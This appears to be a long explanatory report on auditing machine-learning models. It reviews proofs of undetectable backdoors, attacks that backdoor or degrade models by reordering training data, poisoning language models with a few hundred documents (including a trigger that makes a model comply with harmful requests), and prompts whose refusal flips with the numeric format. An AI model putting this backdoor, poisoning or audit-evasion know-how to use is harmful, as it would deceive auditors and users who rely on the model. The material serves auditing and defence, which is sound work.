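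In separate tests on single layers with n = 100 and m = 10, the key produced an output difference of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three outside algorithms reached only 0.03. These keys are far stronger than the theorem allows, so the statistical guarantee does not apply to them. Bogdanov and colleagues think any test able to detect them may be too slow to use, but they have not proved it. Making a key too strong is also risky for the trainer, because a standard lattice algorithm can recover the secret if the pattern is extreme enough.

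An honest developer could use the same technique to establish ownership. Only the trainer knows z, so revealing z proves who trained the model, and anyone can check the claim with two queries. This works only once, because everyone then knows z, but Bogdanov and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that would allow repeated use.

### How far the proofs reach

Both white-box results depend on a random layer that training never changes. They do not apply directly to large language models, because training usually adjusts all of a language model's weights, including those in the first layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random numbers could survive training of every weight.

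The random-features backdoor also turned out to be less useful than it first seemed. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that an attacker with the key needs to change the input much less than in an ordinary adversarial example, which is an input altered to cause a mistake. But Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation, report that an efficient attack can do better without the key. This attack must work about equally well on honest models, since otherwise it could be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones. The tampering remains undetectable, but a capable attacker does not need it. The theorem matters for auditing because it shows how a complete inspection can fail, but it is weaker evidence of practical danger.

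None of the proofs includes an estimate of how often anyone plants such a backdoor. A survey of finished models could not provide one either, because it would miss undetectable backdoors.

Using the backdoor can expose it. In both white-box constructions, the holder activates the backdoor by adding the same secret change to any input. An observer who has both an original input and its altered version can recover this key by subtracting one from the other. Records of a model's use may therefore contain evidence of a backdoor that is absent from its weights.

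Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) tried to extend the proofs to more realistic models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Their result covers any training method, provided that the developer obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its inner workings are unintelligible, and a company might use it to protect trade secrets or private training data. The theorem compares the backdoored model with an honest model that is also obfuscated, so it does not apply if the customer insists on an ordinary network. For language models, the proof also needs a way to hide a signal in normal-looking text, because words, unlike numerical inputs, have no unimportant last digits to hide it in. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and the form of obfuscation required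 is still far too slow for practical use.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on image classifiers of the kinds used in practice. The attack modifies a finished model and covers the changes with random noise. The paper proves that, under a standard assumption, no efficient test can reliably distinguish the result from the original model with only noise added. The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on a common set of test images. Three published backdoor scanners had an average advantage of only 0.12 across nine combinations of network and dataset.

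This guarantee depends on what the auditor can compare the model against. An auditor who has the original file, or just its hash, would immediately see that someone had changed the weights. One who knows the original's accuracy might become suspicious, since the attack lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The proof matters most to a buyer who has only the tampered copy and no reliable record of the original.

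| Result | Models covered | What the auditor has | What undetectability depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with frozen random weights | All weights and the training data | Lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen, compressing random first layer | All weights and unlimited computing power | No unproven assumption, but the gap is small rather than negligible |
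| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks that the developer obfuscates after training | All weights | One-way functions and secure obfuscation exist |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers with added noise | All weights, but not the original model | A weak pattern in a few unknown coordinates is hard to detect |

### The lattice assumptions after the discoveries of late 2026

Several cryptographic discoveries in late 2026 raised the question of whether lattice problems are as hard as these proofs require. The most relevant is a quantum algorithm from Anthropic for some problems on module lattices, which have a repeating algebraic structure that makes encryption faster. The algorithm's running time grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks, but still faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*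 (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and no better attack for ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems of either type. Some of the other findings strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

The random-features theorem appears unaffected. It assumes that no efficient algorithm solves the lattice problems for every lattice, so a fast method for one structured family would not contradict that assumption.

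Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they have not published the details. They describe the weaknesses as unrelated to the lattice papers and say that the US government's standards for quantum-resistant encryption, several of which use module lattices, are not affected. The black-box backdoor does not depend on any particular signature scheme, so a trainer whose scheme turned out to be weak could switch to another.

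If somebody found a fast algorithm for all lattices, the random-features backdoor would lose its proof of undetectability, although auditors would not automatically gain a working detector. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would be as hard to detect as before, but there would no longer be a proof that only the trainer could exploit it.

### Controlling the random numbers before training

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove it sampled them correctly, or several servers could generate them together. In a simple version of joint coin-flipping, each server picks a number and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, which hides the number but prevents the server from changing it. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is random if at least one server chose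 honestly, though the rules must also handle a server that withholds its number to avoid an unwanted result.

In the two families with frozen random layers, the random numbers are the layer's weights. Once the parties have agreed on a source for these numbers, a static check is enough to confirm that the trainer used them, because the customer can generate them again and compare them with the file.

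Even a seed the trainer chose might be good evidence if it is short and is used with a well-known public generator. The trainer could try many seeds, but the chance that any would produce the necessary pattern is tiny. A list of the random numbers is not evidence, because the trainer could have built the pattern into it. An AIBOM field for the seed and generator would therefore be more useful for these models than a complete copy of the random numbers. The generator also has to be trustworthy, and Goldwasser and colleagues recall that one official standard, Dual EC DRBG, turned out to have a backdoor.

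When training changes every layer, the customer also needs evidence that the trainer started from the agreed numbers and followed the agreed steps. The customer could repeat parts of the run, or the trainer could supply a cryptographic proof that the whole computation was correct. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof also helps only a customer who knows exactly which algorithm to ask for. A bank that hires a company for its expertise lets the company choose the method, so a proof that the company followed that method would not rule out a backdoor in it.

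### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Someone who downloads a finished model cannot control the random numbers used in its training. The remaining option is to make any backdoor harmless without knowing whether there is one. Choudhary and colleagues argue that researchers should put more effort into this, since detection has provable limits.

One way to try to disrupt a backdoor is to train the model a little further on trusted data. In tests by Choudhary and colleagues, this weakened the backdoor only in some cases. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can make any network immune to further training. The trainer runs three copies of the network and takes the majority vote of their outputs. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy and cannot change the vote, so the gradient is zero and training leaves every weight unchanged. An auditor who looked at the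 weights could easily spot three identical copies, but a customer who only trained the model further would get no protection.

Goldwasser and colleagues propose a different method, which leaves the weights alone and changes how the customer uses the model. The customer makes several copies of each input with random noise added, runs the model on them and averages the outputs. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, an input and its altered version get nearly the same average, and the attacker can no longer flip the answer. This works no matter how the trainer tampered with the model. But the answers stay accurate only if similar inputs have similar correct answers. The customer must also know roughly how large the attacker's changes can be. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the answers worse, and an attacker who knows the noise level can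 design a backdoor activated by changes larger than that.

Averaging over noisy inputs would not remove the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. Their key makes the model treat x and x + z almost identically for every x, including every noisy version of x, so the average over noisy versions of x is almost identical to the average over noisy versions of x + z.

Self-correction, an older idea from theoretical computer science, works without knowing the size of the attacker's change but requires a precise rule for the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a simple weighted sum of the inputs. For a suspicious input x, the customer picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. For a weighted sum, f(x + r) − f(r) equals f(x). If r varies enough, x + r and r each look like ordinary random inputs, on which the model is usually right,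 and the attacker's careful alteration of x no longer matches the trigger. This protection relies on a known property of the task, so it works regardless of what the trainer hid in the weights. Most questions people ask a language model have no such rule.

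## Experiments on training: the same data in a different order

The strongest proofs about hidden backdoors cover networks with a layer that training never changes. For ordinary networks, the evidence comes from experiments that change one input to training at a time. Data order is easy to vary this way because a training program can read the same stored dataset in any sequence.

### Why order changes the result

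Writing out a whole epoch as one formula shows where order comes in. Shumailov and colleagues give the weights after an epoch of N batches as

θ_end = θ_start − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σ_{k<j} Hⱼgₖ + higher-order terms

Here gⱼ is the gradient of the loss on batch j and Hⱼ is the second derivative of that loss, both at the starting weights. The second derivative measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights change. In a model with many weights, it is a large table of numbers called the Hessian.

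The first sum has one term per batch, so it is the same in every order. The double sum has one term for each pair of batches, which multiplies the earlier batch's gradient by the later batch's second derivative. Swapping the two batches usually changes that term, because the earlier batch has already changed the weights when the program computes the later batch's gradient.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which starts at 0, and is trained with a learning rate η of 0.1. Batch A has the loss ½(θ − 1)² and batch B has the loss 2(θ + 1)². At the start, A's gradient is −1 and its second derivative is 1, while B's gradient and second derivative are both 4.

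| | A, then B | B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| First-order term | −0.1 × (−1 + 4) = −0.30 | −0.1 × (4 − 1) = −0.30 |
| Second-order term | 0.01 × 4 × (−1) = −0.04 | 0.01 × 1 × 4 = +0.04 |
| Final weight | −0.34 | −0.26 |

The result is exact because higher-order terms vanish for two steps on losses of this shape. An inventory would list the same two batches, code and learning rate for both models.

The gap remains when every epoch repeats the same order. The weight settles at about −0.74 if A always comes first and −0.57 if B does, whereas the best value for both batches together is −0.6. With a learning rate of 0.01, the lasting gap shrinks from 0.17 to about 0.016, so lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduces the effect of order in this simple case. A real network has many sets of weights with a low loss, and an early shift in the weights can permanently redirect training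 towards a different set.

The formula explains how order affects training but does not predict the size of the effect. The terms it leaves out grow with the cube of both the number of batches and the learning rate, and a real epoch can have thousands of batches.

Random shuffling limits the effect of data order because the order-dependent terms point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, compares this to a random walk. After 10,000 steps, pushes of equal size in random directions add up to about 100 times a single push, while pushes in the same direction add up to 10,000 times. An attacker who controls the order tries to make the pushes point in the same direction.

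### Attacks that only change the order

Shumailov and colleagues ran the founding experiments in 2021. Their attacker controls how data reaches the training program but cannot edit the examples, their labels or the model's design. A black-box attacker also cannot see the model and knows nothing about the dataset beforehand, while a white-box attacker can compute the model's loss. The malicious code could sit in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the software that samples and fetches the data. For a large model, different organisations may run these components.

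A black-box attacker has to guess which examples the model has high loss on, using a surrogate, a smaller model trained alongside the real one on the same batches. The attacker only collects data during the first epoch, then ranks the examples by the surrogate's loss and delivers them in a pattern, such as from lowest loss to highest. Finding the order that maximises the double sum would take too much computing, but loss is a workable substitute because examples with large errors tend to have large gradients. Black-box reshuffling worked as well as white-box reshuffling, even though the surrogates were considerably less accurate than the models under attack.

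The experiments covered three ways of interfering with the batches:

| Variant | What the attacker changes | Does every example appear exactly once per epoch? |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | The sequence of the batches, but not their contents | Yes |
| Reshuffling | Which examples share a batch | Yes |
| Replacement | Which examples the model sees at all | No, some can repeat and others can be missing |

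A log that counted how often the model saw each example could expose replacement but not reordering or reshuffling.

Shumailov and colleagues tested reordering and reshuffling on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred), and on AGNews, a set of news articles labelled by topic. The ranges below cover four ways of ordering the data by loss.

| Dataset | Normal test accuracy | After reordering | After reshuffling |
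|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

Reordering lowered test accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on CIFAR-100, but had almost no effect on the news articles. Reshuffling lowered it by up to 64, 58 and 34 points on the three datasets respectively. Accuracy on the training data did not reveal the reordering attack. On CIFAR-10, training accuracy rose from 95.5% to more than 99%, because the model was memorising its examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones.

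The figures for reshuffled images understate the damage because each comes from the run's best epoch. That was the first epoch, when the attacker was still only collecting data. In almost all later epochs, the models did little better than guessing.

The figures for reordering depend on the attacker reusing the batches from the first epoch. When the program drew fresh random batches every epoch and the attacker could only rearrange them, accuracy at the same batch size fell by at most 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. Reshuffling examples between batches with fresh data still cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 35% with one pattern and 11% with another. Controlling which examples share a batch therefore seems to matter much more than controlling the order of the batches.

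A brief attack can also have a lasting effect. In some CIFAR-10 runs, Shumailov and colleagues manipulated the data order only in the tenth epoch and kept it random in the others. Ordering the batches from low to high loss left accuracy about 3 points lower at epoch 100. The worst attack, in which every batch held examples of a single category, set training back for more than 90 epochs.

A developer would notice most of these failures, since a model that guesses at random does not pass an ordinary accuracy test. The attack would waste the developer's time and computing, but nobody would probably deploy the model. A backdoor is a more serious problem for an auditor because it can leave the model's score on such a test almost unchanged.

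### A backdoor made from genuine examples

The backdoor attack is possible because a training step uses only the total gradient of a batch. In principle, the attacker can choose genuine examples whose total gradient resembles that of poisoned examples. The model then learns roughly what it would have learned from the poisoned examples, although the training data contains none of them.

Shumailov and colleagues tried this on VGG16, an image classifier, with CIFAR-10, using a flag-like pattern across the picture as the trigger. When the attacker had white-box access, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to 91% of test images carrying the trigger, with a standard deviation of 13 points across target labels. The black-box attack succeeded on 68% of them, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Conventional poisoning, which adds the trigger to training images and changes their labels, succeeded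 on more than 99%.

Each headline figure is the best result from three batch sizes. At the batch size where the white-box attack reached 91%, the black-box attack reached only 56%. A different trigger, made of nine white lines, worked on at most 34% of images with white-box access and 18% without it, compared with about 10% for an unattacked model. The method can work very well, but its success varied greatly with the trigger, the target label and the batch size.

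At the batch size that produced the 91% result, accuracy on ordinary images was 78.5%, compared with 79.6% for normal training. An auditor who searched the dataset for poisoned images would find none, since every image and label was genuine. But this attack used replacement, so a truthful record of every batch would show that the model had seen some examples too often or not at all.

### Later experiments on data order

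Later work supports the finding, but the tests of hostile ordering have used small models. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) analyses the reshuffling attack mathematically for problems in which one set of variables is adjusted to lower the loss and another to raise it. It confirms that a hostile order can slow training. For the well-behaved problems it covers, the bound on the remaining error still shrinks roughly as one over the square of the number of epochs, so the attack delays learning without preventing it. Neural networks do not generally meet the conditions for this result.

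Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller intervention in *Let the Neurons Die*. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative, and a unit that always outputs zero stops learning. The attack is meant to push units into that state by putting certain examples first. Placing 100 selected examples at the front of the 60,000 in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, lowered test accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%.

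That result is weak evidence, because Li and colleagues ran each condition only once. Placing 20 examples first also appeared to do more harm than placing 50, which suggests chance accounts for some of the difference. Adding 200 artificial examples did far more damage, leaving accuracy at about 86–88% in most conditions even though the program shuffled the data. An auditor with a hash of the original dataset would detect those additions, but not the reordering.

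Data order can also affect a model when nobody is attacking it. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks to predict people's incomes and measured the gap in error rates between women and men. The gap varied little across 50 networks trained with the same data order but different initial weights. It varied much more across another 50 networks with the same initial weights but different data orders, about as much as across networks that differed in both. Overall performance varied much less than the gap.

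Ganesh and colleagues also designed orders that could widen or narrow the gap within a single epoch, with little effect on overall accuracy. They report that an attacker could do this even when the training method included a correction for bias. An auditor could measure the gap without the data order by testing the finished model separately on women and men. But without the order, the auditor could not tell whether the gap came from the data, chance or deliberate interference.

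The largest effect of data order alone comes from a toy problem. LeDoux trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers on a clock with 9,973 positions. The training set held 300,000 sums, 0.3% of all those possible, and each run used the same sums in a different order.

| Order of the examples | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|
| Sorted by a regular numerical pattern, the same in every epoch | 99.5% after 487 epochs |
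| One random order, the same in every epoch | 99.5% after 659 epochs |
| A new random order in every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by answer, the same in every epoch | 0.01%, the same as guessing |

The model that received a new order every epoch memorised its training sums but did not learn to add, though LeDoux ran that condition with only one seed. The single repeated random order succeeded with all six seeds, and the numerical pattern with five of six. In an easier version with 97 positions, where the training set covered 26.5% of all sums, reshuffling also worked, and the repeated orders were only about 20% faster. Order determined whether the model learned to add only when the data alone was barely sufficient. Large language models also see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they have no direct equivalent of an order repeated for hundreds of epochs.

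Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to be able to show where the randomness in their batches came from. A developer can shuffle the data independently, but this helps only if the attacker controls nothing between the shuffle and the model. A compromised disk, for instance, could return different examples from those the program requested. Choi and colleagues propose requiring the developer to derive the order from certified random numbers. An outsider could later check that order by repeating parts of the run.

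### Poisoned documents in language models

For language models, the best evidence concerns attackers who add documents to the training data. This changes the dataset, so an auditor who has every document could in principle find the additions, but in practice an attacker needs very few. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) also tested whether it matters when the model sees the added documents.

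In the main experiment, the researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Following a common rule for using computing efficiently, they trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest models. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that number of tokens per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the finished model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

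The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. An inventory that lists each source's share of the data would not show such a small addition.

Souly and colleagues then varied how concentrated the poisoned examples were in the training data. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued its training on data that included poisoned examples, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. These examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and the model received a poisoned batch at every training step, every second step or every fifth step. The frequency of poisoned batches made little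 difference when the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

Packing more poisoned examples into each batch made the attack less efficient, so random scattering, which requires no control over data order, works well for the attacker. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, and a dense batch uses up many examples in one step. They did not test this explanation directly.

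The stage of pretraining at which the model saw the poisoned data also made little difference. The researchers gave ten batches of only poisoned examples to versions of the model that had completed about a quarter, half or nearly all of their training. With the learning rate held constant, the attack worked well after four batches in all three cases.

Placement mattered more in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished language model to a task. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Scattering the poisoned examples through the training data worked best, and putting them at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100. Putting them at the beginning mostly failed because later training on clean data weakened the backdoor.

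Twenty poisoned examples had more effect at the beginning of fine-tuning than at the end. The researchers could not explain why and said this "path dependence" needs more study. When the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, poison at the end had little effect even in larger amounts, because the last steps were small. In a separate test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. An auditor who found poisoned examples in a dataset would need to know the order and the learning rate to judge whether they had affected the model.

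Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors at different rates. In Pythia, continued pretraining weakened them slowly, and the rate depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned data into the batches. The researchers had only three such comparisons and drew no general rule from them. In Llama, enough clean fine-tuning brought the attack's success close to zero.

Training aimed directly at the bad behaviour worked faster. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly reduced the backdoor's success, and similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia. The study therefore does not show that 250 documents on the web could compromise a finished commercial assistant, which goes through extensive training after pretraining. Souly and colleagues note that earlier researchers found that backdoors survived such training in larger models, although those researchers had planted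 them after pretraining.

### Traces of order in finished models

A finished language model can retain some evidence of the order in which it saw its training data, because it tends to remember recent examples better than earlier ones without forgetting the earlier ones completely. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this evidence to test whether one language model derives from another.

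The tester takes a sample of training examples, measures the probability the model assigns to each one, and checks whether examples later in the training order tend to get higher probabilities. If the developer shuffled the data at random, a model with no connection to that training run should show no such trend. The tester can therefore calculate a p-value, the probability that an unconnected model would show at least as strong a trend by chance.

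The trend is faint, with correlations typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. Chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.01 about one time in six over 10,000 examples, but with a probability below 10⁻²² over a million. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo families, and the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. One OLMo model still showed detectable traces of its first epoch after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens.

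The method also exposed an error in the documentation of a widely used Pythia model. The model was supposed to have been trained on a version of its dataset without duplicate documents, but its behaviour matched the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Checking the dataset's hash would not have revealed this, because both datasets were genuine.

To run the test, an auditor needs the training examples in order, or at least a random sample of them with their positions. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a secretive developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. The auditor also needs the model's token probabilities, or enough answers to estimate them, but doesn't need the weights.

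The test was not designed to detect hostile ordering. If an attacker secretly used a different order throughout training, the model should show little connection to the logged order. If the attacker changed only a few batches, most of the log would still be correct and the model would probably pass. The p-value is also valid only if the examples were shuffled randomly. If an attacker sorts them by difficulty, even an unrelated model may assign systematically higher or lower probabilities to the later ones.

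In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on six sets of facts, one after another. The facts described famous people under made-up names, so the model could not recognise them from earlier training. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell which set a name came from using the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text).

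The probe distinguished the first set from the last with about 90% accuracy on names that were not used to train it. Sets closer together in the training order were harder to tell apart. After the model trained for 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training longer on one set made it look more recent, so the signal reflects the amount of training as well as its timing. An auditor could therefore mistake longer training on a set for more recent training.

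The probe was much worse at identifying the stage of individual training examples. When the two stages contained different questions about the same people, it identified a question's stage with only about 60% accuracy, and mixed training erased that signal completely. Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, with models of up to 8 billion weights. An auditor would need access to the activations and, to train the probe, examples from known stages.

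LeDoux argues that existing methods of auditing data cannot detect a manipulated order, but the clock experiment left a clear trace in the weights. The numerical pattern grouped numbers at intervals of 99, and the strongest frequency in the trained model's number representations was 101 (9,973 divided by 99, rounded). This frequency appeared with all six seeds. Someone who suspected that pattern could find it in the finished file, although few real tasks have such a simple mathematical structure.

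| Method | What the auditor must already have | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Training examples with their positions in a random order, and token probabilities or estimates of them | Whether the model derives from that training run |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | The model's activations, and examples from known stages of training | Roughly which stage introduced a topic |
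| LeDoux | The weights, and a guess at the pattern | Whether a simple, regular order shaped the model |

None of these methods reconstructs an unknown order from the weights alone. But they make recording the order more useful, because an auditor can compare the record with the finished model.

### Other training inputs that the files can omit

An attacker who controls the random number generator used in training may be able to set the data order without touching the storage system. Shumailov and colleagues compare a compromised generator in training to one in a payment network. In random-features models, tampered random numbers can provably hide a backdoor from every efficient test.

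**Training code.** An ordinary programming mistake can make batches less random. If a program divides the examples into batches before shuffling, rather than after, the same examples stay together throughout training and only the order of the batches changes. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), a paper on auditing privacy-protecting training, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found about 10,800 files with the correct sequence and 290, or 2.6%, with the wrong one.

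A static audit can find this mistake immediately with a text search, whereas the paper's tests of trained models for privacy leaks could detect it only when the researchers assumed the most powerful attacker. The search shows that the mistake occurs in public code but does not measure how much harm it does.

The code that computes the loss gives an attacker even more direct control, because every gradient comes from it. In the example with two batches, suppose somebody changes the code to halve the loss on batch B. With A first, the weight now ends at −0.12 instead of −0.34, although the data and their order are the same. An auditor can check published training code for such a change, but the developer, or someone who broke into the developer's systems, may have run a different version.

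Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages separately. A hash of the list covers the addresses but not the pages, so an attacker can poison the download by changing a page after it is listed, without altering the list. Even without an attack, two developers who use the same list at different times may train on different data.

Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share of training text that was enough to poison the 13-billion-weight model.

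Storing a hash for every downloaded page would reveal any later change, but would also flag harmless corrections and updated advertisements. If the developer discards every page that has changed, the dataset shrinks as the list ages. Keeping a complete copy of the pages avoids that problem but requires far more storage and may infringe copyright. Even then, the hashes cannot show whether an attacker altered a page before the developer first saved it.

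## Experiments on deployment: the same weights under different settings

Two copies of a model with matching hashes can still give different answers under different runtime configurations. Often the difference is an unintended result of rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Researchers have also built models that behave well under the settings an auditor is likely to use and badly under the settings customers use.

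### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. BF16, a 16-bit format widely used for language models, keeps only two or three. The next number it can store after 1 is 1.0078125. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, whose exact sum is 1.0043:

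| Grouping | After the first addition | Result in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | about 0.0043 | 1.0078125 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1 | 1 |

The halfway point between 1 and the next number the format can represent is about 1.0039. Adding the two small numbers together first brings the total past that point, so it rounds up, but if the computer adds them to 1 one at a time, each sum rounds back to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with more digits, both groupings give the same result.

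A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single number, and different kernels group these additions differently, which can change the rounding errors. These errors are tiny, but they can decide which token comes next when two candidates have almost the same score. The model then continues from different text, so the rest of the answer can change too.

### Batch size and kernels at temperature zero

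Temperature is one of the sampling settings. When it is zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so repeating a request should produce the same answer. In practice, commercial services often return different answers.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the variation in outputs to batch size. It rejects the common explanation that the many cores in a graphics processor (GPU) work at once and finish in an unpredictable order. As evidence, it points out that a GPU can repeat the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result every time.

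In inference, a batch is the group of requests that a server processes together. When there are many requests, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With few requests, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the kernel splits a sum between several cores and combines the parts afterwards. This changes how the additions are grouped, which can change the answer. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the answers seem to them to vary at random.

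Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The company then switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that changes in the order of addition caused the differences, although one harmless question to one model does not show how often the differences matter. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

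Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four models with 7 or 8 billion weights at temperature zero under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, produced different texts under different configurations for more than 90% of 500 maths problems in BF16, but for only 2.2% in FP32.

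The same model's accuracy on a 30-question maths competition varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in BF16, or roughly three questions. On the 500 problems, the standard deviation was only about 1 point, even though most of the texts changed. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation. This kept the share of differing answers below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

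An inventory can't list the batch size in advance, because on an ordinary server it depends on how many people are sending requests at that moment. But a deployer can choose kernels that work the same way at every batch size, and an inventory of the running service could list them and their version.

### The same model in two numeric formats

Serving software often converts a model's weights to another numeric format as it loads them, so the same file may run in BF16 on one server and in FP16, a 16-bit format with slightly more digits, on another. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of this choice by running six models with 1.1 to 7 billion weights in both formats on the same hardware, at temperature zero. Their software settings made repeated runs within each format bit-for-bit identical.

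Between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs in the two formats, depending on the model and the test. With the smallest model, 59 of 100 maths questions did. In 30 of those 59, the two leading tokens had exactly the same score in BF16 where the outputs split. Where the outputs agreed, the leading token usually scored much higher than the next one.

How much this mattered depended on the task. For one model with 3 billion weights, switching formats changed whether the final answer was correct on 19% of maths questions. On a set of programming tasks, 26.2% of the same model's programs were identical in both formats, but 97.6% gave the same result when run.

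Du and colleagues also tried a partial repair that repeats the last step of the calculation in FP32 whenever the two leading tokens are nearly tied. On one type of GPU, it raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points and slowed the model by less than 4%. The benefit disappeared when the server handled eight or more requests at once. An auditor who wants to reproduce a logged answer therefore needs to know the numeric format as well as the weights.

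Changing the format can also affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for prompts that a safety-trained model treats differently in two formats, including harmful requests that it refuses in one and answers in the other. Nobody had tampered with the weights. For Mistral-7B, an open model, the search succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of formats. These rates are for a deliberate search and do not measure how often an ordinary user would come across such a prompt.

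The numeric format is the deployer's choice, although an auditor can list the default in the model's configuration file.

### How quantisation changes the model

Quantisation usually changes a model much more than a switch between 16-bit formats does, because it rounds the weights to a coarse grid. Suppose the grid points are 0.5 apart and a very simple model multiplies its input by a single weight:

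| Stored weight | Weight after quantisation | Output for an input of 10, before | Output for an input of 10, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 0.26 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 0.74 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 5 |

Quantisation makes the first two models very different, though they were almost the same before, and makes the last two identical, though they were very different. An evaluation of the stored file therefore does not cover the quantised model that runs in deployment.

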